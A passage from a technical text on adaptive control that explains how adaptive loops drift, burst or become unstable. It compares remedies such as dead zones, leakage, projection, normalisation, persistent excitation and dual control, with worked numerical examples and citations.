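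A sinusoidal command can also make the system resonate. Mareels numerically computed the boundary between stable and unstable settings for a plant and model that were identical single lags. With a constant command, this system is stable at any adaptation gain, but the permitted gain drops drastically when the command's frequency is near the plant's cut-off. The boundary has no simple formula and is so ragged that Mareels compares it with that of the Mathieu equation, which describes oscillators whose stiffness varies periodically.

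Slow adaptation removes both of these problems, and the third is what remains. Averaging reduces the rule to

θ' = −γ(αθ − β)

where β is the average of yₘ² and α is the average product of yₘ and the output that the plant would give with θ = 1. If α is positive, θ settles near β/α. If α is negative, θ runs away, and a smaller γ only makes it run away more slowly. For a sine wave, the sign of α is the sign of the cosine of the phase difference between plant and model. Mareels gives the model a one-second delay that the plant lacks, which produces a phase difference of ω radians at frequency ω. The prediction is instability for frequencies between π/2 and 3π/2 radians per second at arbitrarily small gains, and the numerical stability map agrees.

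Engineers had come close to this long before. Mareels quotes rules that Donalson and Leondes published in 1963, which required the plant's gain to vary slowly compared with both the plant's dynamics and the adaptation. The rules also called for adaptation to be fast compared with the effect of the command. That regime also works if the command changes slowly enough, but the limit on γR² still applies. Trouble arises between the two regimes, when the command, plant and adaptation all change at similar speeds.

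### Which frequencies push the right way?

The same reasoning extends to model reference control. Between a parameter error and the tracking error lies a transfer function H, and the early proofs required it to be strictly positive real, which implies a positive real part at every frequency. Riedle and Kokotovic (1985), in *A stability-instability boundary for disturbance-free slow adaptation with unmodeled dynamics*, replaced this with a condition that depends on the signals. For a single parameter and periodic signals, slow adaptation is stable if the sum

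(signal energy at ω) × (real part of H at ω)

taken over all frequencies present, is positive, and unstable if it is negative. Here the signal is the one that multiplies the parameter. With several parameters, the sum becomes a matrix and the test applies to its eigenvalues. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, give a self-contained proof.

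The two-variable plant shows what the criterion means in numbers. Let it follow a command r through the reference model yₘ' = −3yₘ + r, with u = −Ky + r and K' = γ(y − yₘ)y. In the absence of lag, K = 7 would match the model exactly. At that gain and with μ = 0.05,

H(s) = (20 − s)/(s² + 9s + 60)

and its real part is positive below about 6.4 radians per second and negative above. At 2 radians per second it is 0.31, and at 10 it is −0.18. A signal that contains both frequencies gives stable slow adaptation as long as its energy at 10 is less than about 1.8 times its energy at 2. The strictly positive real condition would have rejected this plant outright.

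Ioannou and Kokotovic ran this tracking problem in 1982 with γ = 5. The command 3 sin 2t gave a small, bounded error when they added a weak leakage term, which pulls K back towards zero. When they raised the frequency to 10, the output grew without bound, with or without the same leakage. Averaging explains the difference. With no leakage, the average push on K at frequency 2 is upward below K = 7.9 and downward above it, so K tends to settle near 7.9. At frequency 10 the average push is upward for every K from 4 to 16, so K climbs until it reaches the edge of the window. The command alone causes this "high frequency" instability, without any disturbance. The theory assumes slow adaptation, and γ = 5 is not slow, so the agreement is better than the theory guarantees.

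Raising the amplitude from 3 to 15 at the original frequency also destabilised the loop. The averaged direction is still right, but five times the amplitude makes K move about 25 times as fast, which removes the separation of time scales. This is the fast-adaptation failure again, caused by a larger command rather than a larger γ.

The criterion also shows that richer signals don't guarantee stability, even though bursting arises because constant signals carry too little information. Kokotovic and colleagues point out that a loop can drift slowly to instability even under persistent excitation and at infinitesimally small adaptation gains, when too much of the energy lies at frequencies where H has a negative real part. The signals may then be varied enough for the data to identify the parameters, but the adaptive law moves the parameters the wrong way.

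These results are local because the proof treats the signals as independent of the parameters, which is approximately true only near a solution that already works. Riedle distinguishes three things that slowly adapting parameters may do: stay within a set where the loop is stable, drift to infinity while the loop remains stable, or drift into settings where the loop is unstable. Averaging can predict which will happen while the loop is still stable, but it cannot describe what follows once the parameters reach unstable settings.

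The behaviour gets stranger further from the slow regime. Mareels applied a model reference controller designed for a first-order plant to a second-order one and varied the parameters. At first the loop settled normally. It then oscillated steadily, the period of the oscillation doubled repeatedly, and the loop finally became chaotic, all without noise. In another of Mareels's examples, a modified self-tuning regulator brought the output to its target while signals inside the loop moved chaotically.

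## How do dead zones, leakage, projection and normalisation help?

The two-variable plant from the previous section drifts to instability under the law K' = γy². The standard fixes keep the controller u = −Ky and change the adaptive law. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small, leakage pulls K back down, projection caps it, and normalisation slows adaptation when signals are large.

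The table shows the effect of each repair on that plant with a = 4, μ = 0.05 and γ = 5, for which a fixed K must lie between 4 and 16. The sensor has a constant offset d, so the controller receives e = y + d and uses it to adapt K. Each run starts from K = 7. The numbers are calculated as in the earlier drift example.

| Repair | Adaptive law | Offset 0.1 | Offset 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | K' = γe² | K passes 16 after 709 s | K passes 16 after 28 s |
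| Dead zone | K' = γe² while abs(e) > 0.1, otherwise 0 | K stops at 8 | K heads for 24 and passes 16 |
| Leakage | K' = γe² − 0.06K | K settles at 5.55 | K settles at 9.8 |
| e-modification | K' = γe² − 0.06·abs(e)·K | K settles at 8.1 | K settles at 15.1 |
| Projection | K' = γe² while K < 12, then 0 | K stops at 12 | K stops at 12 |
| Normalisation | K' = γe²/(1 + e²) | K passes 16 after 711 s | K passes 16 after 30 s |

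### Dead zones

Peterson and Narendra published the dead zone in 1982, after Egardt's earlier suggestion. Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, give a version whose proof takes two lines. Their plant is

x' = θφ(x) + u + d

where φ is a known function, θ an unknown constant and d a disturbance of size at most D. The controller is u = −cx − θ̂φ(x), with c a fixed gain and θ̂ the estimate of θ. The adaptive law is

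θ̂' = γxφ(x) while |x| > D/c, otherwise 0

Let V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ), the same kind of energy function as in the six-step proof. While adaptation is on, V' = −cx² + xd, which is negative because |x| exceeds D/c. While adaptation is off, θ̂ stays constant and x is small. V therefore stays bounded, and so do x and θ̂.

The designer must know D in advance. The law also guarantees only that x ends up within D/c of zero, and this usually remains true even if the disturbance later disappears, because the threshold does not change.

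In the two-variable plant, e shrinks as K rises, and adaptation stops when e reaches the threshold δ, at K = a + ad/δ. With δ = 0.1, K stops at 8 for an offset of 0.1 and at 24 for an offset of 0.5, and it stays below 16 for offsets up to 0.3. A designer who tested the loop with an offset of 0.1 would see K stop after about 15 seconds and could easily conclude that the drift problem was solved.

### Leakage

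Leakage, which Ioannou and Kokotovic proposed in their 1982 report, needs no bound on the disturbance. For the simple plant x' = ax + u + d, the law becomes

K' = γx² − σK

with σ a small positive constant. Let M again be any constant greater than a, and V = x²/2 + (K − M)²/(2γ). The unmodified law gave V' = −(M − a)x² + xd, which contains nothing to discourage a large K. Leakage adds the term −(σ/γ)K(K − M), and completing the squares gives

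V' ≤ −(M − a)x²/2 − σ(K − M)²/(2γ) + d²/(2(M − a)) + σM²/(2γ)

Only the first two terms grow with x and K, so V must fall whenever x or K is large enough. Both therefore stay bounded for any bounded d.

The last term causes trouble because it remains even when there is no disturbance. With d = 0, the controller can no longer hold y at zero, since K would decay until it fell below a and the plant became unstable. The only balance is at K = a, where γy² = σa. With the numbers in the table, this gives y = 0.22. Ioannou and Kokotovic give the general rule that leakage causes an error of order √σ even without unmodeled dynamics, so halving the error requires reducing σ by a factor of four.

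They also prove that leakage helps against the lag itself. If μ is small enough and σ is larger than μ, there is a region of starting points from which all signals stay bounded and the tracking error shrinks to a small residual. They advise setting σ equal to the largest μ the designer expects.

Their simulations show how far this can be trusted. These runs use the tracking set-up of the previous section.

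| Command r | μ | Initial error | Leakage σ | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sin 2t | 0.01 | 1 | 0.06 | small |
| 3 sin 2t | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 | bounded, somewhat larger |
| 3 sin 10t | 0.05 | 1 | 0, 0.02 or 0.06 | unbounded |
| 3 sin 10t | 0.05 | 1 | 0.08 | bounded |
| 15 sin 2t | 0.05 | 1 | 0 or 0.06 | unbounded |
| 3 sin 2t | 0.08 | 1 | any | unbounded |
| 3 sin 2t | 0.05 | 2.5 | any | unbounded |

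For the fast command, leakage of 0.06 satisfies σ > μ but still fails, while 0.08 succeeds. The theorem applies only when μ is small enough and gives no figure for this, so a designer has to find a working value by simulation. At μ = 0.08, the plant is stable for any fixed K between 4 and 8.5, which includes the ideal gain of 7, but leakage cannot keep the loop from failing because it acts too slowly to stop K from overshooting.

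### Bursts caused by leakage

Leakage can also cause bursting, which it might be expected to prevent. The results below come from numerically integrating the two equations for the simple plant with no lag and no disturbance, starting from y = 1 and K = 3, with a = 4, γ = 5 and σ = 0.06.

1. K rises to about 6.2 within a second, and y begins to die away.

2. With y almost zero, only the leakage term is active, and K declines by 6 per cent a second.

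3. After about 8.5 seconds K falls below 4. By then y is only about 0.0001, so the loop looks perfectly calm, but y has begun to grow.

4. After about 18 seconds y is back up to 0.78. This drives K up again, and the cycle repeats.

Without lag, the bursts get smaller and y eventually settles at 0.22. Linearising the equations shows that small oscillations about that point grow whenever μ exceeds about 0.037, so the bursts never die out when μ = 0.05. An offset of 0.1 happens to prevent this, because the constant error holds K at 5.55, safely above 4.

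*Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification* (Hsu and Costa, 1987) showed that the leakage term alone can cause bursts. The 1986 conference version, *Bursting Phenomena in Continuous Adaptive with a Forgetting Factor*, concluded that some published results needed revision. *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage* (Rey, Bitmead and Johnson, 1991) reported the same behaviour in model reference control, echo cancellation and signal prediction when the inputs were not persistently exciting. It interpreted bursting as an oscillation of the adaptive system, which fits the calculation above.

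Narendra and Annaswamy's e-modification of 1987 multiplies the leakage by the size of the error, so that it stops when the error does:

K' = γe² − ν|e|K

For the simple plant with a disturbance, where e = x, this gives

V' ≤ −|x| [(M − a)|x| − |d| + (ν/γ)K(K − M)]

The bracket is positive once x or K is large, so both are bounded. In the example that burst under ordinary leakage, with ν = 0.06, y goes to zero and K settles at about 6.3. But leakage that weakens with the error also resists drift less. With an offset of 0.5, K settles at 15.1, just below the limit of 16, whereas ordinary leakage holds it at 9.8.

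The size of the signals matters as well. Blažič, Matko and Škrjanc, in *A New Leakage Term in the Adaptive Law*, point out that if all signals double, the normal adaptation term quadruples while ordinary leakage is unchanged. A value of σ tuned for small commands can therefore be far too weak for large ones. Under e-modification the leakage doubles, which is still not enough to keep the balance. They propose leakage proportional to the square of the signals, so that both terms change together. Applied to the present regulator, with zero as the nominal gain, their law becomes

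K' = γe²(1 − σ'K)

K then approaches 1/σ' but never passes it, so in this example their leakage works as a soft cap.

### Projection

In 1982, Kreisselmeier and Narendra proposed keeping the parameters inside a known set. In the single-parameter case, the law runs as usual until K reaches the edge of the allowed range, then blocks any update that would take K outside it, so K is always bounded. If the ideal value lies inside the range, the rule only blocks movement away from that value, so the Lyapunov proof still holds and the other signals stay bounded too. Without a disturbance, the output still goes to zero, which leakage can't guarantee.

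A cap on K also prevents some of the regulation failures in the previous section. Without a disturbance, K never falls, so it either reaches the cap or stays below it. If it reaches the cap, the loop becomes linear with a constant gain, and y goes to zero as long as the loop is stable at that gain. If K stays below the cap, the area under y² is finite and y also goes to zero. This holds for any starting point and any γ. A cap of 12 therefore prevents the failures in the run that started from y = 2.4 and the run with γ = 30. It doesn't prevent the failure in the run with μ = 0.07, where the highest stable gain is 10.3, but a cap of 10 would have prevented all three.

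The weakness is that the designer must know where to put the cap. A cap of 12 is safe only while μ is below 0.0625. If wear slowed the actuator to μ = 0.1, the highest stable gain would be 6, but K could still drift up to 12.

In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem that covers the plant in the Rohrs counterexample. The slow part of their plant is first-order, with an unknown constant a of known maximum size. The law slows adaptation smoothly as the feedback gain approaches its cap. The main condition is that the loop is stable with the gain frozen at the cap, for every a in the allowed range. All signals then stay bounded for any bounded command and any starting state.

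In the proof, a large enough error drives the gain up to its cap in a short time, during which the error can grow only by a limited amount. At the cap, the loop behaves almost like a stable linear loop, so the error shrinks. The gain can leave the cap only after the error has become no larger than the reference model's output. If the error grows again, the sequence repeats, and the same bound applies each time.

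For Rohrs's plant, if a is at most 1 in magnitude, the conditions of Hussain and colleagues allow any cap on the feedback gain K between about 2 and 13. All of these caps are above the ideal gain of 1 and well below the stability limit of 17. However, their theorem assumes one adapted parameter, where Rohrs adapted two, and no disturbance. It therefore applies more directly to his run with a sinusoidal command than to his runs with disturbances. In his run with a constant disturbance, the drift equation implies that a cap of 13 would stop K from growing after about six minutes, before it could destabilise the loop.

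If the loop is stable at the cap for every plant in the range, as the main condition requires, a fixed controller with that gain would be stable too, so adaptation isn't needed for stability. It can still improve performance, because the gain can settle near the value that matches the reference model instead of staying unnecessarily high. This is a more modest benefit than the 1980 theorems promised, which was stability for plants that no single fixed controller could handle.

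### Bursts inside the allowed set

Projection bounds the parameters, but the allowed set may still contain values that make the loop unstable for the actual plant. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) gives an example with the plant y' = u + d and two adapted parameters. The feedback parameter can lie between −4 and 4, and its correct value is −1.

For 85 time units the command is small and the disturbance is d = −5y. This disturbance is indistinguishable from extra damping in the plant, so the estimator moves the parameter towards 4, which produces strong positive feedback. Then the disturbance vanishes and the command becomes larger. Without the apparent damping, the positive feedback makes the loop unstable, and the output bursts until the parameter recovers. This happens in every cycle.

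With a smaller disturbance, a burst can be just as large, but it requires a smaller command and a longer drift beforehand. Tsakalis proves more generally that, for estimators that converge to the right parameters whenever the data are rich enough, the worst-case error in a burst is proportional to the size of the allowed set, however small the disturbance. Enlarging the set as a precaution therefore makes the worst burst larger.

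Adding a dead zone of 0.6 to the same example greatly reduces the bursts but increases the average error, and the error peaks close to 2 while the command is large. A more elaborate scheme uses the data and a known bound on the noise to rule out parameter values, shrinking the allowed set as it runs. After the early cycles, this keeps the parameters away from the destabilising region, and the error still goes to zero when there is no disturbance.

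Neither remedy works in general if the plant changes, and changing plants are the main justification for adaptive control. While the signals carry no information about the plant's true parameters, those parameters can move without producing any error, so a controller with a dead zone does not update its estimates. The error then appears all at once when the signals change.

### Normalisation

Unmodeled dynamics are harder to handle than a bounded disturbance because the error they cause grows with the signals, so no fixed threshold can cover it. Normalisation divides the adaptation signals by a measure of signal size, which turns this error into a bounded one. A dead zone, leakage or projection can then handle it like any other bounded disturbance.

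Laurent Praly developed this approach in the early 1980s with a dynamic measure of size. A typical version, which Tsakalis uses in the example above, is

n' = −0.75n + u² + y²

The adaptive law divides by 1 + n, where n is a signal that depends on past inputs and fades gradually. It therefore still reflects recent inputs whose effects have not yet come through the unmodeled dynamics. In the usual proofs, the designer has to know roughly how quickly the effects of past inputs die out in those dynamics, so that n does not fade faster than they do. The fast part of the plant must also be weak enough over the frequencies that matter.

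The simplest form, K' = γy²/(1 + y²), shows both the benefit and the cost. K can never rise faster than γ, however large y is. For the simple plant without lag, the quantity

(K − a)² + γ ln(1 + y²)

stays constant, where the unnormalised law had γy² in place of the logarithm. Starting from y = 100 and K = 3, K ends at about 11 instead of 228. But slower adaptation also takes longer to stabilise a plant that starts out unstable. From y = 1 and K = 0, the output peaks at 6.9 instead of 2.0.

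Normalisation alone does almost nothing to prevent drift, because dividing by 1 + e² hardly changes the law when e is small. In the table at the start of the section, it delays the failure by only two seconds.

The added 1 in the denominator, which prevents division by zero, has a cost of its own. Miller (2017), in *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited*, shows this for a sampled plant

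y(next) = 2y + u

where the estimator starts with the coefficients 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. The controller then chooses u = −0.5y, so y grows by half at each step. If y starts at one millionth, the signals are so small that the normalised law barely moves the estimates. After 17 steps y has grown about a thousandfold and the estimates are practically unchanged. The smaller the starting value, the larger the growth before adaptation takes effect. No constant can therefore bound the growth for all starting values, which rules out exponential stability, the steady proportional decay that an ordinary stable linear loop has.

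Miller removes the added constant, so that even tiny signals produce a full correction, and projects the estimates onto a known set. An optional rule skips the update when the prediction error is too large to have come from wrong parameters and must be mostly noise. The allowed set has to be bounded and convex, meaning that it contains every point on a line between two of its members. It must also exclude plants in which a pole and a zero cancel. Under these conditions, the theorem states that

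signals at step k ≤ cλᵏ × (initial signals) + a sum of past commands and disturbances, with weights cλ, cλ² and so on for older ones

with λ below 1. Old disturbances therefore fade exponentially, and doubling the bound on the disturbance at most doubles its contribution to the bound on the signals. The result needs no persistent excitation, and it still holds if the plant changes slowly with occasional jumps, or has a limited amount of unmodeled dynamics.

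The proof treats periods of high and low noise separately. When noise is large compared with the signals, it may ruin the estimates, but the signals are by definition no larger than a multiple of the noise. When noise is relatively small, the estimates change slowly enough on average for the loop to behave like a stable one. This guarantee is much closer to what engineers expect of a controller than boundedness alone. The theorem does not specify how large c is, so a brief but large transient remains possible.

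### Choosing by what is known

The repairs require different knowledge, and Sanei and French prove that this difference can determine which is better. They compare a dead zone with projection by the worst-case sum of three peaks: the largest state, the largest input and the fastest change of input. Many earlier comparisons ignored the input, so they did not penalise a controller for using large or abrupt inputs to keep the output small.

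The dead zone has the lower cost if the designer knows a bound on the disturbance but has only a very loose bound on the parameter. Under projection, a loose parameter bound lets the estimate drift for a long time, and with a high gain even a small reversal of the disturbance makes the input change abruptly. Projection has the lower cost if the parameter bound is good and the disturbance bound is very loose, because the dead zone is then so wide that it leaves large errors uncorrected. In either case, the ratio between the two costs can become arbitrarily large. The projection result requires a sufficiently large range of possible parameters, and the proofs are for the one-parameter plant described earlier, though Sanei and French outline extensions to larger systems.

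Designers can combine these methods, and they usually combine normalisation with one of the others. But a combination may require the designer to know everything that each method requires separately. The scheme with the shrinking set, for instance, requires an initial parameter set, a bound on the disturbance and a bound on the effects of the initial conditions.

### Doing without the bounds

Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) argue in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* that none of the older methods achieves everything a designer would want when no bounds are known. Projection needs a bound on the parameters. A dead zone alone gives only local robustness, meaning it works for limited disturbances and starting errors. Leakage needs no such bounds, but it can't guarantee that the state ends up as close to zero as the designer specified in advance.

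Their scheme, Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression (DADS), does guarantee this for a certain class of plants. It doesn't try to estimate the plant's parameters. It adapts a single gain ρ by the law

ρ' = Γ · max(V(y) − ε, 0)

where V measures the distance of the state from zero, ε is the tolerance that the designer chooses, and Γ is the adaptation gain. The gain rises while V exceeds ε and otherwise stays constant. The controller combines this with nonlinear damping, which reacts more than proportionally to large states and so keeps them bounded before ρ has had time to adjust.

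Under the theorem, V eventually falls to ε or below and ρ settles at a finite value for any bounded disturbance and any bounded parameters, even if they vary with time. The proof is that once ρ is large enough, the controller overcomes the disturbance and makes V − ε decay exponentially. The area under V − ε is then finite, so ρ can rise only a finite amount further.

Karafyllis and Krstic test DADS in simulation on an unstable plant with two state variables and the disturbance 2 sin t. Under an ordinary adaptive controller without leakage, the parameter estimates drift. Leakage of 0.2 stops the drift, but the state keeps oscillating noticeably. DADS keeps the state near zero without drift and uses less control effort than either. The comparison covers only one plant and one setting of each controller, so it illustrates the theorem but is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

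The assumptions are that the controller measures the whole state and knows the sign of the input's effect, and that every disturbance enters where the input could cancel it. They also exclude unmodeled lag, the problem that started the crisis, so the gain can rise as far as the tolerance requires. In the two-variable plant, a constant load of 2 on the input would require a feedback gain of 24 to hold y within 0.1, but the actuator's lag makes the loop unstable above 16. Karafyllis and Krstic treat one class of unmodeled dynamics in a separate paper, but no adaptive law can make a proportional controller meet a tolerance if the required gain makes the loop unstable.

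## Can excitation fix the problem, and what does exploration cost?

Dead zones, leakage and projection limit the damage when an adaptive loop's signals carry too little information. Excitation supplies the missing information. The engineer adds a varying signal to the command, or the controller adds one to the plant's input, until the data determine every parameter. This can make the loop much more robust, but the extra signal also disturbs the plant, and at the wrong frequencies it causes the instability it was meant to prevent.

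### Persistent excitation

Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the adapted parameters. In the controller that Rohrs simulated, φ consists of the command r and the output y. By the standard definition, which Annaswamy and Fradkov give, φ is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrating from t to t + T, for every t

Here φφᵀ is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and I is the identity matrix. The condition means that for any fixed combination of the signals, with weights whose squares add up to one, the integral of its square over every window of length T is at least α. If some combination stayed at zero, one could change the parameters in the direction given by its weights without changing the controller's output, and no amount of data would reveal the change.

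A constant command fails the test because r and y both settle to constants, and some combination of two constants is always zero. A sine wave passes because y lags r, so no fixed combination of the two stays at zero. In general, each sine wave in the command lets the controller identify two parameters, so an MRAC controller for a plant of order n, with roughly 2n parameters, needs about n frequencies.

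Counting frequencies does not measure how strong the excitation is. The table gives this strength for Rohrs's two signals when r is a sine wave of amplitude one and the loop matches the reference model 3/(s + 3). The calculation uses a simple gradient estimator, which predicts an output from φ and corrects its parameters with an adaptation gain of 0.01.

| Frequency of r (radians per second) | Average excitation in the weakest direction | Time constant of learning | Largest parameter error from a disturbance of 0.1 (root mean square) |
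|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | never learns | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.00028 | 100 hours | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 69 minutes | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 17 minutes | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 44 minutes | 0.52 |

The main benefit of excitation is exponential convergence. With one parameter and no disturbance, the parameter error obeys θ̃' = −γφ²θ̃. If the integral of φ² over every window of length T is at least α, the error is multiplied by at most e^(−γα) in each window. Suppose a disturbance adds at most c to the error in each window, while a fraction q of the old error remains. The disturbance's accumulated contribution then never exceeds c/(1 − q). Without excitation, q equals one and this bound disappears, so the parameter estimate can drift.

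The same calculation explains why the tolerance can be tiny, as Rohrs and colleagues warned. At 0.1 radians per second the output follows the command almost perfectly, so r and y are nearly the same signal and the data barely distinguish their two parameters. The command satisfies the definition, yet a disturbance of 0.1 can shift the parameters by 6, when their ideal values are about 1 and 1.5. Modelling error that pushes the parameters the wrong way at an average strength of 0.001 can also overwhelm the excitation at 0.1 radians per second, but not at 1.

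### Dominant richness

The table's calculation leaves out unmodeled dynamics, so it may make moderately fast commands look better than they are. Ioannou and Kokotovic therefore ask for dominantly rich inputs, which have the necessary variety at frequencies below those where the unmodeled dynamics matter. A command that is too slow gives little information about the parameters, and one that is too fast makes adaptation move them the wrong way, so the useful frequencies lie in a band between the two. A plant may have hardly any usable band if its unmodeled dynamics begin close to the bandwidth of the reference model.

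Ioannou and Kokotovic exclude square waves and random signals, which they call "the traditional favorites of the adaptive control literature". For slow adaptation this is too strict. Kokotovic and colleagues write that the averaging criterion gives dominant richness a precise meaning. In the earlier tracking example, the criterion allowed up to 1.8 times as much energy at 10 radians per second as at 2. A square wave with a frequency of 2 radians per second has only a twenty-fifth as much energy at 10 as at 2, and its other harmonics are too weak to make it fail the criterion. However, the 1982 theorem, which does not assume slow adaptation, requires a bound on how fast the command changes, and a square wave's jumps violate that bound.

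Filtering can widen the band if the designer does it correctly. To avoid the extra lag that Rohrs warned about, Kokotovic and colleagues put a filter F into the adaptive law so that it multiplies each term of the criterion by |F|², which changes the weights but not the phase. With the filter 2/(s + 2), the permitted energy at 10 radians per second in the tracking example rises from 1.8 times the energy at 2 radians per second to about 23 times. To choose the filter, the designer must know roughly which frequencies push the parameters the wrong way.

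A good command doesn't guarantee good signals inside the loop because, as Ioannou and Kokotovic point out, adaptive feedback generates the plant's input, and none of the schemes of the time could restrict that input's frequencies. Excitation therefore works best when combined with the other repairs. According to *Dominant richness and improvement of performance of robust adaptive control*, several robust schemes guarantee only that the tracking error is small on average, so it can still be large at times. Adding a dominantly rich command gives these schemes exponential convergence.

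A regulator must hold its output constant, so its command cannot be varied to provide excitation, and a probing signal has to be added instead. Lozano-Leal (1988), in *Robust Adaptive Regulation Without Persistent Excitation*, notes that this signal must be large enough to outweigh the disturbances and unmodeled dynamics, which conflicts with keeping the output error small. The signal also disturbs any neighbouring loop.

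### Probing and caution

Alexander Feldbaum asked in 1960 how much a controller should disturb the plant to learn about it, a problem he called dual control. Every input affects both how well the plant is controlled now and how much the controller can learn from the next measurement. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the two components of Feldbaum's controller as probing, to improve identification, and caution, to keep the control action stable.

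A one-parameter plant shows the conflict. Let

y = bu + noise

where the noise has variance one and the target for y is 1. The controller's estimate of b is 0.5, with variance p = 1.

A certainty-equivalent controller treats the estimate as correct and applies u = 1/0.5 = 2, however large p is. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes this controller's learning as purely passive, because it learns only what it can from its ordinary inputs.

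A cautious controller minimises the expected squared error of the next step, which is (0.5u − 1)² + pu² plus the noise. The best input is 0.5/(0.25 + p) = 0.4. Greater uncertainty makes the input smaller.

The table compares these inputs with a compromise, u = 1. After the first step, the controller updates its estimate of b, then uses the cautious rule without further learning. The expected costs exclude the unavoidable noise.

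| First input | Cost of the first step | Cost of each later step | Total with 1 later step | Total with 10 | Total with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 76 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 60 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 7.9 | 43 |

Each input performs best in one of the three cases. Probing helps only if the controller has enough time left to use what it learns. Certainty equivalence does well in the last column by luck, because the low estimate of b led to a large, informative input.

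Caution can also stop learning altogether. The DTU Compute lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) call this the turn-off phenomenon. If p rises to 10 in the example, the cautious input falls to 0.05, and the next measurement reduces p by only 0.23. If changes in b add more than that to p at each step, p keeps rising and the input keeps shrinking. The slides therefore recommend cautious control only for plants whose parameters are nearly constant, which excludes many of the plants that need adaptation.

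An optimal dual controller would avoid both faults. In principle, dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the last step. But to evaluate an input, the calculation must account for what the controller would learn from every possible measurement, the best input after each of those measurements, and so on to the end. It must therefore cover every state of knowledge the controller could reach. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) reduces a problem with one unknown parameter to a two-dimensional state of knowledge, which a computer can handle. With four unknown parameters and a Gaussian description of the uncertainty, the state of knowledge has 14 dimensions (4 means and 10 variances and covariances). A grid with ten values for each has 10¹⁴ points, even before including the state of the plant.

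Practical dual controllers are therefore approximations. Many add active probing to a cautious controller, for instance through an extra term in the loss function (Wittenmark, 2002, *Adaptive dual control*). Exact solutions exist for special cases. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives one for single-input plants where an opponent chooses the worst disturbances and model parameters. In this solution, the optimal policy becomes certainty equivalence once the controller has collected enough data.

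Certainty equivalence is optimal when the plant is linear and known, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. The controller can then treat its estimate of the state as the true state, and because its inputs do not affect the accuracy of that estimate, probing would gain nothing. Bar-Shalom and Tse stated that certainty equivalence is optimal in linear-quadratic problems if and only if the control has no such effect. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts, Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the "only if" part and gave a counterexample. When b is unknown, however, the input multiplies b and so affects how accurately the controller can estimate it.

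### The price of exploration

Learning theorists have measured the cost of exploration in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem with the plant

x(next) = Ax + Bu + w

where w is Gaussian noise and the cost at each step is quadratic in x and u. The learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. Its regret is the total cost it pays minus the cost of the best fixed linear controller for the true plant. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the lowest achievable regret over T steps grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves this rate. The learner computes the optimal controller for its current estimates, adds random noise to the input, and re-estimates the plant at intervals that double in length.

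The square root comes from balancing two costs. Let the exploration noise have variance t^(−1/2) at step t.

1. The noise costs about t^(−1/2) per step, because the cost is quadratic. Over a million steps, this adds up to about 2√T = 2,000 units.

2. By step t, the learner has accumulated about 2√t units of information, and its squared estimation error is roughly the inverse, 1/(2√t).

3. The extra cost of a slightly wrong controller is proportional to the squared error. The optimal controller sits at the bottom of a smooth valley, so small mistakes cost very little.

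4. Adding 1/(2√t) over a million steps gives about √T = 1,000 units.

The total is about 3,000 units, up to constants that depend on the plant. Other schedules give higher totals. With noise of constant variance one, estimation error adds about 14 units, but the noise adds a million. If the variance shrinks as 1/t, the noise adds 14 units, but the remaining estimation error adds about 75,000.

Other researchers had conjectured that a cleverer method might avoid the square root and make regret grow only logarithmically, as it can when the plant is known and only the costs change. Simchowitz and Foster ruled this out with an argument that explains the identification problem throughout adaptive control. If the learner applies u = −Kx exactly, the data determine only the combination A − BK, which many different plants share.

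For example, take a scalar plant with A = 1 and B = 1. If the two terms of the cost have equal weight, the best gain is about 0.62. With this gain, the plant with A = 1.31 and B = 1.5 produces exactly the same data, but its best gain is 0.68. To tell the plants apart, the learner must deviate from the gain of 0.62, which raises the cost if that gain was right. Let E be the total squared deviation. The deviation adds about E to the cost, and the remaining uncertainty adds about T/E over a run of length T. The sum is smallest when E = √T, where it equals 2√T. More sophisticated exploration cannot change this growth rate.

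These rates are weak evidence of safety, because regret adds up costs over the whole run and does not limit how bad any one moment can be. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) points out that certainty equivalence achieves near-optimal regret only if its controller already stabilises the plant, which requires small initial uncertainty. It proposes a method that explores the parameters whose uncertainty prevents a certainty-equivalent controller from stabilising the plant. Simchowitz and Foster's bound on the extra cost of a wrong controller also applies only near the true plant, and its constant can be huge. For the scalar plant above, the bound is more than 6,000 times the squared estimation error. The schedule also makes the noise largest at the start, when the effect of a given input is most uncertain.

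The noise is white, with equal energy at all frequencies, which Ioannou and Kokotovic excluded. It does no harm here because the theorem assumes that the learner measures the whole state and has a model of the right order, so there are no unmodeled dynamics to excite. The theorem also assumes that the disturbances are random and independent from step to step; arbitrary disturbances need a different theory.

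Shrinking noise is not persistently exciting either, because the excitation in a window of fixed length goes to zero over time. The total information still grows and the estimates still converge, but the loop has no fixed margin against a disturbance that doesn't shrink. The estimates also become slow to adapt when the plant changes. After a million steps the noise variance has fallen to 0.001, and the next million steps supply only about 40 per cent as much information as the first million. A learner that must follow a changing plant has to keep exploring, so the total performance it gives up grows in proportion to time.

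### Learning without constant probing

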